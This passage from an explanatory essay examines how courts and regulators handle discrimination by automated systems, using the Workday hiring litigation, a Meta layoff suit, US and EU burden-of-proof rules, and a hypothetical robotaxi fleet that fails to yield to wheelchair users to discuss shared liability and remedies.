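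Lin then asked for a fresh look at whether Workday possessed the data anyway because it was on Workday's servers, and in July the answer was no. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that each customer has a separate, password-protected account, which Workday's contracts prevent it from freely opening.

The plaintiffs could not see Workday's bias tests either. Its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so the tests were confidential. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but the magistrate judge held that this did not oblige it to reveal the results. The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports to the government about its workforce, because Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring.

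On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin not to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants, and to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

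Workday also says that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, wherever they applied. A more informative test would compare older and younger applicants to the same employer before and after it turned on the feature, but that requires the employers' data.

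Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. As of mid-November 2026, no court had found that Workday's software discriminates.

Employees can have just as much trouble getting evidence about their own employer. Reuters' *Meta lawsuit highlights issues on discriminatory AI tools* (2026) describes a suit by 26 people who say that Meta used AI to choose whom to lay off. They claim that it targeted them because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. In July 2026 Judge William Orrick refused to stop Meta from completing the layoffs while the case went on, noting that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened".

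The 26 employees had also agreed to private arbitration, which prevented them from bringing a class action. Because arbitration is confidential, an employee who uncovered a discriminatory pattern might be unable to tell the others. Passengers often accept similar clauses in the terms of a ride-hailing app. The woman at the crossing accepted no terms, so she could probably go to court, but she would have fewer company records to start from than a passenger.

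### Who has to prove what?

If a job applicant in the United States proves that a hiring practice has a disparate impact by race or sex, the employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Congress wrote these steps into the main employment discrimination law in 1991.

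Age discrimination law is less favourable to applicants. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does not let them sue over disparate impact. Lin ruled that it does, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

The federal government has largely stopped helping with such claims. In April 2024, the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* promised that federal agencies would apply existing law to automated systems. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, also filed a brief supporting the agency theory in Mobley's case, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*.

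In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and the EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so people can still sue. But they lose an investigator with the power to demand data, which Mobley lacks. The Justice Department still pursues some discrimination in transport. Its cases against Uber and Lyft rely mainly on drivers' outright refusals of disabled riders, which are easier to prove than a statistical gap.

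Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Employers there can't blame the software, but applicants still have to show that discrimination occurred.

Indirect discrimination does not require intent in European law either. As Zuiderveen Borgesius explains, the victim must first show that a practice disadvantages a protected group, and the organisation can then defend the practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The first step is difficult because a bank's customer, for example, cannot see whom else the bank's software has refused.

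EU equality directives make this step somewhat easier. Once a claimant shows facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must prove there was none. In *Danfoss*, a Danish case from 1989, employees could not understand how their pay was set. The EU Court of Justice held that if women earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the pay system did not discriminate.

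In a later case, Galina Meister, a software engineer, applied unsuccessfully for a job in Germany and wanted to know whom the company had hired. The Court ruled in 2012 that she had no right to be told, but that a national court could count the company's complete refusal to disclose anything towards a presumption of discrimination. The same reasoning would make it riskier for an employer that uses hiring software to refuse to disclose information.

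These rules would help a wheelchair user less. The EU directives on services cover race and sex, but the directive that covers disability applies only to work. A wheelchair user refused a taxi would have to rely on national law, which in some countries goes further. It is also doubtful that a taxi provides any service to a pedestrian it fails to stop for.

### When several organisations contributed

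Suppose the fleet's 48 failures to yield to wheelchair users had three causes. The developer's software often predicts that people in wheelchairs will wait. To avoid needless stops, the operator has set the taxis to brake only when the estimated chance that someone will cross reaches 20%, up from 10%. In a few cases, remote staff also told a stationary taxi to drive on because they had not noticed someone at the kerb.

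The operator replays all 48 events, correcting one mistake at a time. Correcting the predictions prevents 36 of the failures, restoring the old threshold prevents 18, and removing the remote instructions prevents 6. These add up to 60, more than the 48 events, because some failures needed two mistakes, and correcting either would have prevented them. The blame therefore can't be divided neatly into percentages.

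The affected pedestrians should not have to divide responsibility between the operator and the developer either. The operator put the taxis on the road, so it should answer to the pedestrians for all 48 failures and then settle with the developer. If the operator could reply that the developer was mostly to blame, and the developer could reply that the operator had chosen the threshold, the pedestrians might get no remedy even though both replies were true.

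The Workday rulings similarly suggest that a developer should answer for patterns its software learned, and an operator for settings it selected. But the rulings interpret employment statutes at an early stage of a case, so they do not settle who is liable for a taxi. The distinction is also less clear than the spreadsheet example implies, because the same 20% threshold might be harmless with good predictions and discriminatory with bad ones.

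A remote assistant should normally answer only to their employer. An earlier appeals ruling, discussed in the 2024 order in the Workday case, held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under two federal employment discrimination laws, partly because an employer that has to pay damages will quickly correct its staff. A taxi operator has similar control over its assistants, since it sets how many taxis each one watches and how long they have to respond. If it hires another company to provide the assistants, it should still answer to the public for their mistakes.

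Buyers of automated systems rarely make all the important design choices, as Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out in 2018, and some effects appear only once a system is in use. An operator should therefore ask for test results by group before it signs a contract, and record every setting it changes and why. The contract should also say who must produce the data if someone alleges discrimination. Otherwise, each company could send a taxi passenger to the other, as happened to the Workday plaintiffs.

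### Choosing a remedy

The remedies for the fleet's failures would help different people.

| Remedy | What it could mean here | Who benefits most | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Taxis stop whenever anyone is at the edge of a marked crossing | The next people to cross | More needless stops |
| Compensation | Payments to people the taxis did not yield to | People already affected | Nobody else is safer |
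| Retraining | The developer trains the software on many more wheelchair users | Wheelchair users wherever the software runs | It takes time and may create new errors |
| Suspension | The regulator bars the taxis from certain crossings, or from the road | Anyone at serious risk | Passengers lose a service |
| Published group results | The operator reports failures by group every quarter | People deciding whether to trust the taxis, and future claimants | It corrects nothing by itself |

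Group evidence fits individual cases worst when it is used to decide compensation. If the taxis had failed wheelchair users only as often as other people, there would have been 20 failures instead of 48. The disparity accounts for the other 28, but the statistics do not show which 28. On average, each of the 48 people has a 58% chance of being among them.

Civil courts often require a claim to be more likely true than not, and all 48 people could win on that test. With 36 failures instead of 48, the probability would be 44%, and nobody could win on the statistics alone. Replays would give a fairer result because they test each event separately.

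An order to stop a practice does not require that kind of proof. Lin held that applicants can seek such an order if they were denied the chance to compete on an equal footing and intend to apply again, even if they would not have got the job. Their qualifications might matter if they sought money. A wheelchair user who crosses the same street every day has a similar interest in getting the taxis corrected, whatever caused a particular near miss.

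Correction should come first, since a temporary rule can protect people while the developer retrains the software. Confirming that the retraining has worked is harder. If the new yield rate is about 95%, measuring it to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 encounters with wheelchair users, and this fleet would need almost 14 months to have that many. Staged tests would be much quicker, and the operator should keep the temporary rule until they are finished.

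Regulators can impose much tougher remedies. According to the 2024 joint statement, the Federal Trade Commission had banned one company from using facial recognition for surveillance and made others destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. Taking a fleet off the road would be justified if the failures were severe and the operator could not control them. But it would remove a service that some blind passengers prefer and put human drivers back at the same crossings. Closing a few difficult crossings to the taxis instead might prevent most of the harm.

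Publishing outcome statistics would cost little and would give the next person who complains the figures that Mobley has spent years trying to get. New York City already requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly bias audit. Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day. The audits cover race and sex but not age or disability, so they would have left out two of the three grounds on which Mobley sued. A rule for taxi fleets should include disability and require the number of encounters as well as the percentages, so that readers can tell 35 out of 40 from 352 out of 400.
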